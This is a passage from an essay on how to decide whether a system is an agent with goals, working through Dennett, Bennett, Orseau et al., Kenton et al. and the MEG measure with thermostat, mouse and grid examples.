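Dennett tests the strategy of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires on the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted above all to stay there, it would rationally stay put, which is what it does. Dennett still excludes the lectern, because the strategy gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The strategy does help to predict a chess player's move. A position may offer about 35 legal moves, of which Dennett thinks perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Someone who assumes that the player wants to win can ignore most of the rest before seeing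 the move.

The thermostat barely passes this test. Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs but says even this is too generous. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it makes its states about heat. Engineers could give it an eye to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit it, and it would make more sense to say that its beliefs were about room temperature. Dennett finds no "magic moment" in this series at which real representation begins.

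### Martians who need only physics

Wooldridge and Jennings say that, roughly, the more we know about a system, the less we need beliefs and desires to explain it. This seems to make agency depend on the observer's ignorance. A householder may find it useful to say that the thermostat wants the room warmer, while an engineer doesn't need to. If the thermostat is an agent only for the householder, people might be agents only for observers who don't know enough physics to explain human behavior without beliefs and desires.

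Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with this objection. Suppose Martians arrived who could calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street, and so predict closing share prices days in advance. They could predict everything people do without mentioning beliefs, just as engineers can predict what a thermostat does.

Dennett replies that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". The Martians can predict each finger movement of a broker who orders 500 shares by telephone. But countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a pattern that really exists.

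He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour with the boss and will stop to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating details such as how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision.

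This is a good answer to the claim that beliefs exist only for ignorant observers, but it changes what the test measures. The Martian's prediction is at least as accurate as the human's, so the advantage of the intentional stance is that the human needed far less information.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) develops this idea with six images of 900 dots. A program prints black and white bars and flips some of the dots at random, from 1% in one image to 50% in another. Sending an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, we can instead send a short description of the bars and a list of about nine errors. Locating each error takes some 10 bits, so the list takes about 90. With 25% of the dots wrong, even the best code saves only about 170 of the 900 bits. With 50% wrong, it saves nothing, because the bars have disappeared.

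Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. But the observer still has to choose which data to describe, how many errors to accept and what language to use. In *True Believers*, Dennett accepts that two ways of ascribing beliefs to a person might do about equally well, and that there would then be no further fact about which is right.

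Calling something an agent is justified only if a description in terms of goals works better than both the full list of its particles and other short descriptions. Being compressible isn't enough, since striped images are compressible too.

### Bennett's unity condition

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its wants when chemical explanations are deeper and more precise. He thinks explaining it by wants is justified only if doing so groups together behaviours that chemistry would leave separate, which he calls the unity condition. He doesn't think it is enough that we often don't know the chemistry, or that we are free to look at the animal however we like.

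Suppose that whenever a sea creature detects a chemical C, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. One link between stimulus and movement covers everything it does, so we don't need to mention wants. Now suppose that an animal digs when it smells roots, chases when it sees a rabbit and waits by a stream when it hears fish. All that these triggers have in common is that the animal can do something to get food in each situation, and all that its movements have in common is that they tend to get food. If we say that the animal wants food, we can also predict that it will go after the next rabbit somehow, without knowing which muscles it will use.

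Bennett allows for mistakes by the animal. Its situation only has to seem to its senses like others in which it could get food, so a fox that stalks a wooden duck may still be looking for a meal.

The thermostat fails the test because one rule, that the circuit closes at 19 degrees and opens at 21, covers all its switching. Dennett had written that an intentional system "of any interest" would need a complex structure. Bennett would drop that qualification and say that a simple device isn't genuinely an intentional system. He accepts that unity is a matter of degree, but says that some things have too little of it to count.

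McCarthy offers a possible defence of ascribing beliefs to thermostats. We can ascribe the same beliefs to all of them, whether they use metal strips or electronic sensors, so the beliefs group together mechanisms that differ physically. This is true, but the rule about 19 and 21 degrees groups them just as well without mentioning beliefs.

It is harder to say what counts as a single mechanism. Every move a chess program makes comes from the same code, so in one sense a single mechanism produces them all. Bennett could answer that the positions in which the program sacrifices a piece share no visible feature except that the sacrifice gains an advantage. But the code is still a rule that leads from positions to moves. The objection to it is its length, since it may run to many thousands of lines, while "it tries to win" is only a few words.

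The table gives each hard case a description with a goal, a rival without one, and a situation for comparing them.

| Case | With a goal | Without a goal | A situation for comparing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | It wants to match the air's temperature | The gap in temperature halves every hour | Its temperature in two hours' time |
| Clock | It wants to show the right time | Its hands turn at a fixed rate | It shows the wrong time in Australia |
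| Calculator | It wants to display the right answer | It follows rules for arithmetic and keeps a fixed number of digits | It may give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3 |
| Light switch | It wants to do as we wish | Pressure closes or opens a circuit | A falling book turns on the light |
| Payroll program | It wants to pay people what they have earned | It applies the pay rules to the hours entered | It pays for 400 hours when a clerk meant 40 |
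| Thermostat | It wants the room to be at 20 degrees | It turns the heater on at 19 and off at 21 | A candle under the strip turns off the heater |
| Bacterium | It wants food | It keeps swimming while certain chemicals get stronger | It swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food |
| Chess program | It wants to win | Its complete code | It misses a win that lies beyond the depth of its search |
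| Person | She wants to catch a train | No usable description | The bus doesn't come, so she takes a taxi |

Except in the person's case, the description without a goal gives better predictions in the situation listed. Someone could explain most of the goal-based description's failures by adding a false belief, such as the light switch thinking the book wanted light, but only after seeing what happened, as with the lectern. The chess program's code also gives better predictions, but it is so long that nobody would use it to guess the next move. Whether the program counts as an agent therefore depends on how much accuracy we will give up for a shorter description.

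### Ten steps to the right

A small example shows how to weigh accuracy against simplicity when deciding whether something is heading for a goal. On an 11-by-11 grid, an object starts at the left edge, moves right ten times and stops at the right edge.

If it moves at random, each of the four directions has a probability of ¼ at every step. The probability of these ten moves is then (¼)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,050,000. Suppose instead that it walks by a shortest route to one of the 121 squares, and that each square is equally likely to be its goal. The probability that its goal is the square where it stopped is 1/121, and the only shortest route there is straight along the row. The evidence therefore favours the goal hypothesis over random movement by

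(1/121) ÷ (1/1,048,576) ≈ 8,700 to 1.

This looks decisive until we consider a third possibility, that the thing always moves in one fixed direction and stops at the edge. There are only four directions, so the probability of what we saw is ¼. The evidence favours a fixed direction over a goal by

(1/4) ÷ (1/121) ≈ 30 to 1.

Both hypotheses fit the run perfectly. The fixed-direction hypothesis is more probable because it spreads its probability over only four possibilities, compared with 121 for the goal hypothesis. The figure of 8,700 to 1 was correct, but it compared the goal hypothesis with random movement, which was a weak alternative.

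The odds of 30 to 1 also depend on our choices. If the thing had moved along the bottom row and we had allowed only the four corners as goals, both hypotheses would have given the run a probability of ¼. Someone who thought before the run that a goal was 100 times as likely as a fixed direction would still favour a goal afterwards, by about 3 to 1.

More runs would help more than arguing further about the odds. Suppose we start the thing on the left edge again, but five rows lower. If it still has the same goal, it will go up as well as right and stop at the same square as before. If it has a fixed direction, it will stop at the end of its new row. One such run would refute one of the two hypotheses, at least if neither allows for slips.

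### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. In their view, a falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. They find the two descriptions of a thermostat about equally simple. One part of the go program AlphaGo can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, far longer than "it wants to win at go".

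Their observer starts by giving agents and devices a probability of one half each. Let M_g be the average probability that the agent hypotheses give to the observed moves, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let M_d be the same average for devices. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach a particular one of the four balloons. It usually makes one of the best moves for that goal but errs at an unknown rate. A device responds only to what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons) and to its last move. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, exact rules. Devices can also depart from their rules at random.

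The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability of the moves, so a lower score is better, and a gap of g between two scores means odds of e^g to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
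| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | At least 30 million to 1 for a device |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned and went to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

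For the run along the walls, the scores that Orseau and colleagues report imply odds of about 100 billion to 1 in favour of a device, but the probability they print beside those scores implies odds of only about 30 million to 1 in the same direction.

Most of these verdicts match what a person would probably say. The slow route to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one, because the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon by simple reactions outweighs the wasted steps. But the experimenters chose every sequence of moves, so the results show how the method classifies movements that already look purposeful or mechanical to people. Orseau and colleagues say that comparing the method with human judgements would be informative.

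The odds are enormous, but some of them depend heavily on which hypotheses the experimenters included. For the run in which the triangle changed course, they let agents switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without switching, the agent score for the same run is 92.14, and the evidence favours a device by about a trillion to 1. For the run along the walls, Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but they did not include this among the four goals. The evidence therefore favoured the device rules over the hypothesis that the triangle was seeking a balloon, which few observers would have suggested.

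The method also assumes that every system is either an agent or a device. A hypothesis that gave each direction a probability of ¼ would have scored about 139 on the random run, better than both the agent and the device hypotheses. The reported 92% probability of a device means only that the device hypotheses did less badly than the agent hypotheses.

We can apply their formulas to the ten steps to the right. Assume that the thing faces the same situation each time, with an empty square ahead and a last move to the right. The device hypotheses begin by giving a move to the right a probability of ¼, and after n such moves they give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). The probability of all ten is

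¼ × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286.

The agent hypotheses also leave the rate at which the thing fails to make the best move to be estimated from its behaviour. After n best moves in a row, they give another best move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the probability of ten in a row is 1/11. If there are four possible goals and one of them is the final square, the agent hypotheses give the ten moves a probability of at least ¼ × 1/11 = 1/44, and the evidence favours an agent by at least 6.5 to 1. If all 121 squares are possible goals, they give the same ten moves a probability of only about 1 in 1,300, and the evidence favours a device by more than 4 to 1.

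Including every possible hypothesis does not avoid such choices. Orseau and colleagues consider all the rules a computer could follow, and give a rule whose shortest program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so that shorter rules count for more. But some of these programs contain a goal and a planner that works out how to reach it. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, using a program that is longer by the length of the planner. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, however long the system goes on behaving like one. This limit is generous, but it depends on the choice of programming language rather than on the system.

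They also consider a prior that penalizes programs for taking a long time to run. Planning takes time, and only devices are penalized for it, so "everything may look like an agent". As an example of a correction, they suggest doubling the penalty on agents for the length of their goals. They don't argue for doubling it rather than tripling it, and watching the system couldn't settle which is right.

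Enough runs will overcome any reasonable prior when two hypotheses predict different things, as a goal and a fixed direction do on a new row. But if one class of hypotheses contains a copy of everything in the other, more runs can't overcome the prior. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and say the probability reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

### Consistent beliefs and goals

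In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its being a rational agent with particular beliefs and goals, rather than comparing predictions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the state of the environment is partly hidden. Given a system and a POMDP, one can check whether the system's internal states behave like beliefs about what is hidden, and whether it acts optimally given those beliefs.

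Suppose a burglar alarm contains a counter that goes up by one every minute there is a noise and down by one every minute there isn't. An intruder is either present all night or not at all. There is a noise in two minutes out of three if an intruder is present, and in one out of three if not. Each noise should then double the odds that someone is there, and each silence should halve them. If the odds start even, a count of 2 stands for odds of 4 to 1, and the counter changes exactly as a rational belief would. If the alarm sounds whenever the count is 2 or more, it acts optimally for someone who thinks a minute of false alarm is three times as bad as a minute with an undetected intruder.

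The test does exclude some things, such as a counter that only went up. But the alarm passes it in more than one way. Suppose noises occur in three minutes out of four with an intruder and one out of four without. A count of 2 then means the odds of an intruder are 9 to 1, and the alarm is optimal for someone who thinks a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed intruder. Other combinations of belief and goal also fit, so we can't tell which the alarm has, even when we can see its whole mechanism.

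McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which combinations of belief and goal fit a system's behaviour, considering nothing else about the system. They assume that an observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of percepts. The observer imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, sends back percepts and sometimes produces a "success", which the system may be unable to detect. This environment represents what the system believes and needn't resemble the real one. The combination fits if the system's behaviour makes at least one success as likely as possible in that environment.

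As with utility functions, some combination fits every system. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask when a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour for some imagined environment. They find that this holds if and only if the behaviour is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. Their construction resembles the proof that every agent function maximizes some measure. In the imagined environment, any departure from the behaviour makes success impossible. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the full mathematics.

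By this standard a light switch has a goal that singles out its behaviour, but a bacterium that tumbles to a random new direction doesn't. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to anyone who hopes to detect agents by watching them, including Orseau and colleagues. Orseau and colleagues ask how much probability all the goals on their list together give to the behaviour, rather than whether some goal fits it, so the theorem doesn't refute them. A goal of the form "do exactly this, then exactly this" takes as long to state as the behaviour, so a prior that favours short goals would give it little weight. But the theorem does mean that their method has to rely on the prior to exclude non-agents, because requiring only that some goal fit the behaviour excludes nothing.

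They also prove a result about how beliefs can change. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. It has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step and entering state X. Otherwise it fails and enters state Y. It can't tell which state it is in. Only action A succeeds in X, and only action B succeeds in Y. The system should choose B, because its choice matters only if the first step failed. To an observer, it acts as though it were certain of being in Y, although Bayes' rule would give Y a probability of only 10%.

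McGregor and colleagues show that this holds in general. If a system's behaviour is optimal for an imagined environment, it remains optimal, after each new percept, for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that no success has happened yet. An observer who has found one belief and goal that fit can therefore keep revising them, and doesn't have to invent new ones at every step as with the lectern. The result can fail when a system has too little memory. A driver who can't remember whether he has already passed a junction may do best to turn off at random, and no belief that updates in this way fits his behaviour.

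They say a crucial part of Dennett's idea is missing from their work, because they can't yet say which of the many fitting combinations is better or more natural. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, which takes limits on memory and computing power into account. But such limits wouldn't count against the light switch's goal, because a single line can describe everything the switch does.

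## Feedback, goals and adapting when consequences change

If all we know about a light switch is what it does, we can't refute someone who insists that it wants to obey us. An experimenter can get more evidence by swapping the wires, so that the press that used to turn the light on turns it off, and seeing whether the switch adjusts. Several accounts of agency rely on tests like this. They treat a system as goal-directed if it reaches or keeps some state from many starting points and despite disturbances, or if it changes its behaviour when that behaviour stops bringing the state about.

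### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose without referring to the internal workings of the thing that has it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

Their definition of behaviour is as broad as the textbook's definition of an agent, since it covers any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. They say the term would be too broad to be useful without adjectives to narrow it. Behaviour is active if the thing itself is the source of the energy. This excludes a thrown ball, and also a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays outside it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define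 a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event.

"May be interpreted" raises the same problem as Russell and Norvig's "can be viewed as". Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that their definition is vague, and rely on examples. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself.

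What the torpedo has is negative feedback, which means that the remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. Suppose it is 8 metres to one side of its proper line, and at each step it corrects a fraction k of the error:

new error = (1 − k) × old error

If k is 0.5, the error goes from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. If k is 1.5, it goes to −4, 2 and −1, so the torpedo overshoots each time but still closes in. If k is 2.5, it goes to −12, 18 and −27, and the torpedo swings more and more widely until it misses.

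Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this last kind of failure in a machine that chases a light, and compare the machine to patients with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. In 1943 this was a conjecture from an analogy. But a scientific grouping should support this kind of inference, which uses what engineers know about machines to predict something about organisms that the definition doesn't mention.

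The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried an attack on the essay, a reply and a rejoinder. In the attack, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected that the essay's definitions were too broad. Under them, he argued, a perfectly static object "behaves" if the things around it are moving. He took "correlation" to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

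For example, a firework rocket that veers off and lands in a pond has supplied its own energy and ended in a definite spatial relation to the pond. Only the vague phrase about interpretation in the definition of purposeful behaviour could stop us from calling the pond its goal.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor objected to almost everything in the earlier paper. They imagined a car following a man down a road to run him over, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and automatic controls were steering instead of a driver. The example also shows how to deal with the firework. The car turns after the man if he dodges, but the firework would have come down in the same place even if someone had moved the pond.

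The definition therefore depends mainly on feedback, but taken literally it still gives odd results. The stone at 40 degrees in a closed box of cooler air is the source of the heat it gives off, so its behaviour is active. The gap between its temperature and the air's controls how fast it gives off heat, and the flow slows as the gap closes. If we call equal temperature its goal, the stone has negative feedback. A cold stone in warm air would not qualify, because it only takes in energy. A thermostat would qualify only together with the heater and its fuel, because on its own it controls the heater's energy from outside, much as the bird controls the wind's.

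### Parts that make up for each other

The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a more careful version of this approach in a 1961 book and in lectures in 1977. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), Nagel came to require that the system have at least two variables that no known law of nature connects. A change in one would move the system away from its goal, and a change in the other compensates. For example, when a cold wind draws more heat from a person's skin, the person shivers and produces more heat. No law of physics connects wind speed with shivering, since a corpse in the same wind doesn't shiver.

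Nagel also required persistence, meaning that the system continues towards its goal when something interferes. He used this requirement against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who had defined goal-directed processes as those controlled by a program, such as the one in an organism's genes. Nagel pointed out that the knee-jerk reflex runs on a built-in program but doesn't persist towards a goal.

A marble in a bowl is a good test of the independence requirement. It rolls back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed. If the bowl is round with radius R, and the marble has mass m and is a small distance x from the bottom, gravity pulls it back along the surface with a force of about mgx/R, where g is the strength of gravity, so x determines the force. Nothing in the marble varies separately and makes up for the push, so it isn't goal-directed. A pendulum also fails the requirement, because its angle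 θ from the vertical fixes the restoring force at mg sin θ. So does the hot stone, because the difference in temperature fixes the flow of heat.

A thermostat with its heater passes the test. Opening a window changes how much heat the room loses, and the heater changes how much it gains. Unplugging the heater while the window is open shows that physics alone doesn't link the two.

This is a clear improvement on the 1943 definition, but the result depends on which variables we pick. A pendulum's angle and speed are independent, because we can release it at any angle with any push. When it hangs to the left it accelerates to the right, and with a little friction it ends up at rest at the bottom, so someone could say that the speed makes up for the angle. A defender of Nagel would reply that the speed is only the rate at which the angle changes, not a separate part that corrects it. That reply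 requires an account of what makes a part separate. The marble's restoring force also depends on an arrangement of parts, since it would be absent on a flat table, and it isn't obvious why flattening the bowl differs from unplugging the heater.

Nagel accepted some of this. According to Suppes, he thought that saying independence is relative to the laws we know was an honest admission about the state of science. In 1961 he had already noted that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

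### Changing what an action does

The thermostat copes with an open window because running the heater still warms the room. A harder test is to change what the heater does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm will set a different price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it won't change if the pipe gets wider.

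They state this precisely with causal diagrams, which have a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" is an intervention on the needle, and since it doesn't bring rain, there is no arrow from the needle to the weather.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), which affects whether it gets cheese (U). The diagram is D → X → U. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of cheese is

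0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

D, X and U are ordinary variables, which take a value on each run. Kenton and colleagues also give each of them a mechanism variable that describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is how likely the cheese is to be on each side, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing. If an experimenter picks up the mouse once and puts it on the left, she intervenes on X. If she changes the ice for every run from now on, she intervenes on the mechanism of X, and the mouse has a chance to learn about the change. She then waits until the mouse's behaviour settles and records its new rule.

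| Chance of going the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |

A mouse that wants cheese and learns from experience will change its choice whenever either number changes, so arrows run from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D. A clockwork mouse that always went right would do equally well in the first situation, but no arrows would lead to its rule.

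The procedure for finding agents starts without labels on the variables. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, the experimenter fixes all the others by intervention, changes one of the pair and draws an arrow if the other responds. She then cuts links between variables to see which arrows between mechanisms remain. If she cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, so that where the mouse ends up no longer matters, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. It still responds to changes in the cheese when the cheese has no further effects, so she labels U as something the mouse values for its own sake. If she cuts the link between D and everything that follows, the mouse stops adapting. This shows that it was adapting because of the effects of its choices, so she labels D as a decision.

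A utility function can be constructed to fit any system, but requiring an agent to adapt keeps this from making every system an agent. The vacuum cleaner that never sucks maximizes a score for moving between dirty squares, but its rule stays the same if we change what moving does or what earns the score. Calling it an agent in this sense would mean falsely predicting that its rule would change.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, the strongest of which is that every agent maximizes expected utility no matter what the experimenter changes. The proof therefore covers ideal agents and does not guarantee that the procedure will classify real mice and people correctly. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find every decision, but it may label other things as decisions too. It also treats agents that share a utility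 function as a single agent, so it could not distinguish a robot assistant from its owner if they shared one.

The distinction between variables and their mechanisms has helped to correct an earlier analysis. A program that recommends articles may push its users towards extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues proposed scoring such a program on the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, and argued from a causal diagram that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's mind. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers usually build the model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they read, the model's predictions would change, and so would the program's policy. The program would therefore adapt to its own influence on people, which the earlier diagram didn't show because it had no mechanism variables.

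### The rewired thermostat

Suppose an engineer replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room when switched on. The thermostat still closes the circuit at 19 degrees and opens it at 21. On a cool morning the room is at 18, so the circuit is closed and the machine runs. The room gets colder, and the circuit stays closed because only warming to 21 would open it, so the negative feedback has become positive. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the installed thermostat is not an agent.

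A designer who knew about the new machine would have reversed the rule, so that the circuit closed at 21 and opened at 19. If we count the designer's work as part of the system, the system does adapt. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They consider this an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

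A controller that learns can do without the designer. Once an hour, let it run the machine for ten minutes and rest it for ten, and take b as the change in temperature while running minus the change while resting. For the rest of the hour, when the temperature is T, it switches the machine on if

b × (20 − T) > 0

With the old heater, the room warmed by 1 degree when the heater ran for ten minutes and cooled by 1 degree when it rested for ten minutes, so b was 2. At 18 degrees the product is 4, and the heater comes on. If the new machine cools the room by 1 degree while running, and the summer sun warms it by 1 degree while the machine rests, b becomes −2 at the next trial and the controller reverses its rule. The product is now −4 at 18 degrees, so the machine stays off, and 4 at 22 degrees, so it comes on.

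One could object that this controller doesn't change its rule either, because its agent function takes in the whole percept sequence, including the hourly trials, and stays the same after the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues can answer that a policy is what the mouse does within a run, and that it adapts from one run to the next. So the controller's policy changes if a run lasts an hour, but if a run lasts a year, the controller has one fixed policy with a long memory. The device doesn't determine how long a run is, so an observer has to decide.

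The hard cases show how much depends on whether we count the maker.

| Case | A change in what its actions do | Does it adapt by itself? | Does it adapt if we count what produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Ice water replaces the air, so its heat no longer warms its surroundings | No | No, nobody made it for a purpose |
| Clock | New gears make the motor turn the hands backwards | No | Yes, the maker would reverse the motor |
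| Calculator | A fault in the display swaps 6 and 9 | No | Yes |
| Light switch | Someone swaps the wires | No | Yes |
| Payroll program | The bank starts to read pounds as pence | No | Yes, the programmer would multiply by 100 |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | The chemical it swims towards now leads to poison | Not if its response is fixed | Yes, over many generations |
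| Chess program | The player who is checkmated now wins | Only if it can read in new rules | Yes |
| Person | Someone swaps the hot and cold taps | Yes, after a surprise | Yes |

The person is the only clear agent in the table unless we include the makers, in which case every artifact is an agent again and only the stone is left out. Even the stone counts if a householder heats it to warm a bed, since she would pick another if it stopped giving off heat. This wide reading still differs from the textbook definition because it attributes the light switch's adaptation to the electrician and the manufacturer, and we can test that attribution.

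*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* contrasts this approach with its own method, which considers only the finished machine and whether its internal states can stand for beliefs. By that method, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting on its surroundings, because the "actions" exist only in the interpretation. Such a machine can't pass Kenton and colleagues' test, since it does nothing whose consequences we could change.

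Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables an observer includes. If we leave a decision out of the diagram but keep the things it affects, the procedure labels those things as decisions. So if we leave out the designer but let the thermostat's rule change as the designer would have changed it, the switching looks like the thermostat's own decision.

### Measuring goal-directedness

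The causal test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how strongly a system's behaviour indicates a given goal. They start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They then compare predictions based on the goal with the prediction that every action is equally likely.

Someone who wants the cheese may be good or bad at getting it, so one utility function has to yield a whole range of predictions. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. In the simplest case this means choosing action d with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d). If β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts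 the system best:

MEG = average log-probability of the actions given the goal − average log-probability if all actions are equally likely

If cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going the right way. The average log probability of the mouse's move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a random guess it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of about 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

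Doubling every utility doesn't change a system's MEG, and its MEG is zero for a goal that it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions affect next week only through what they do to tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow is at least as high as its MEG for next week, provided that any utility function is allowed. An observer looking for long-range goals therefore doesn't have to wait for the long-range results.

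They tested the measure on a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent must get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind blows the agent an extra square upwards 30% of the time. As they made the best policy act at random more often, its MEG fell towards zero, both for the true goal and for the best-fitting goal that a small neural network could find. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. MEG for the true goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as if reaching those were its only goal.

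Both results make sense, but they come from one small artificial world, and MacDermott and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. They warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems. The score also depends on what the observer measures, so a system may score low because it is pursuing something the observer did not record.

The rewired thermostat shows a further limit of MEG. Suppose that the room is equally often too cold and too warm, and that the goal is to move it towards 20 degrees. With the heater in place, the thermostat always makes the right choice and scores 0.69. With the cooling machine and the summer sun, it always makes the wrong choice but still scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts perfect failure just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. The minus sign would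 show that the thermostat is now failing, but each score describes its behaviour in only one set of conditions, so neither shows whether it would adapt.

MEG also compares the goal only with random behaviour. If a toy car can only drive to the right, and its charger is always on the right, it gets the maximum score for the goal of reaching the charger. If the charger were moved to the left, the car would still drive right and miss it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's might distinguish true goals from those that only fit the behaviour in familiar conditions, but they leave this to later work.

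In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) have since built a graded notion of agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They classify a thermostat as having only the simplest form of action, with no model of outcomes and no adaptation, so it doesn't qualify. But they assign these grades by describing each kind of system, without an experiment or a formula like MEG's.

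### When nobody can run the test

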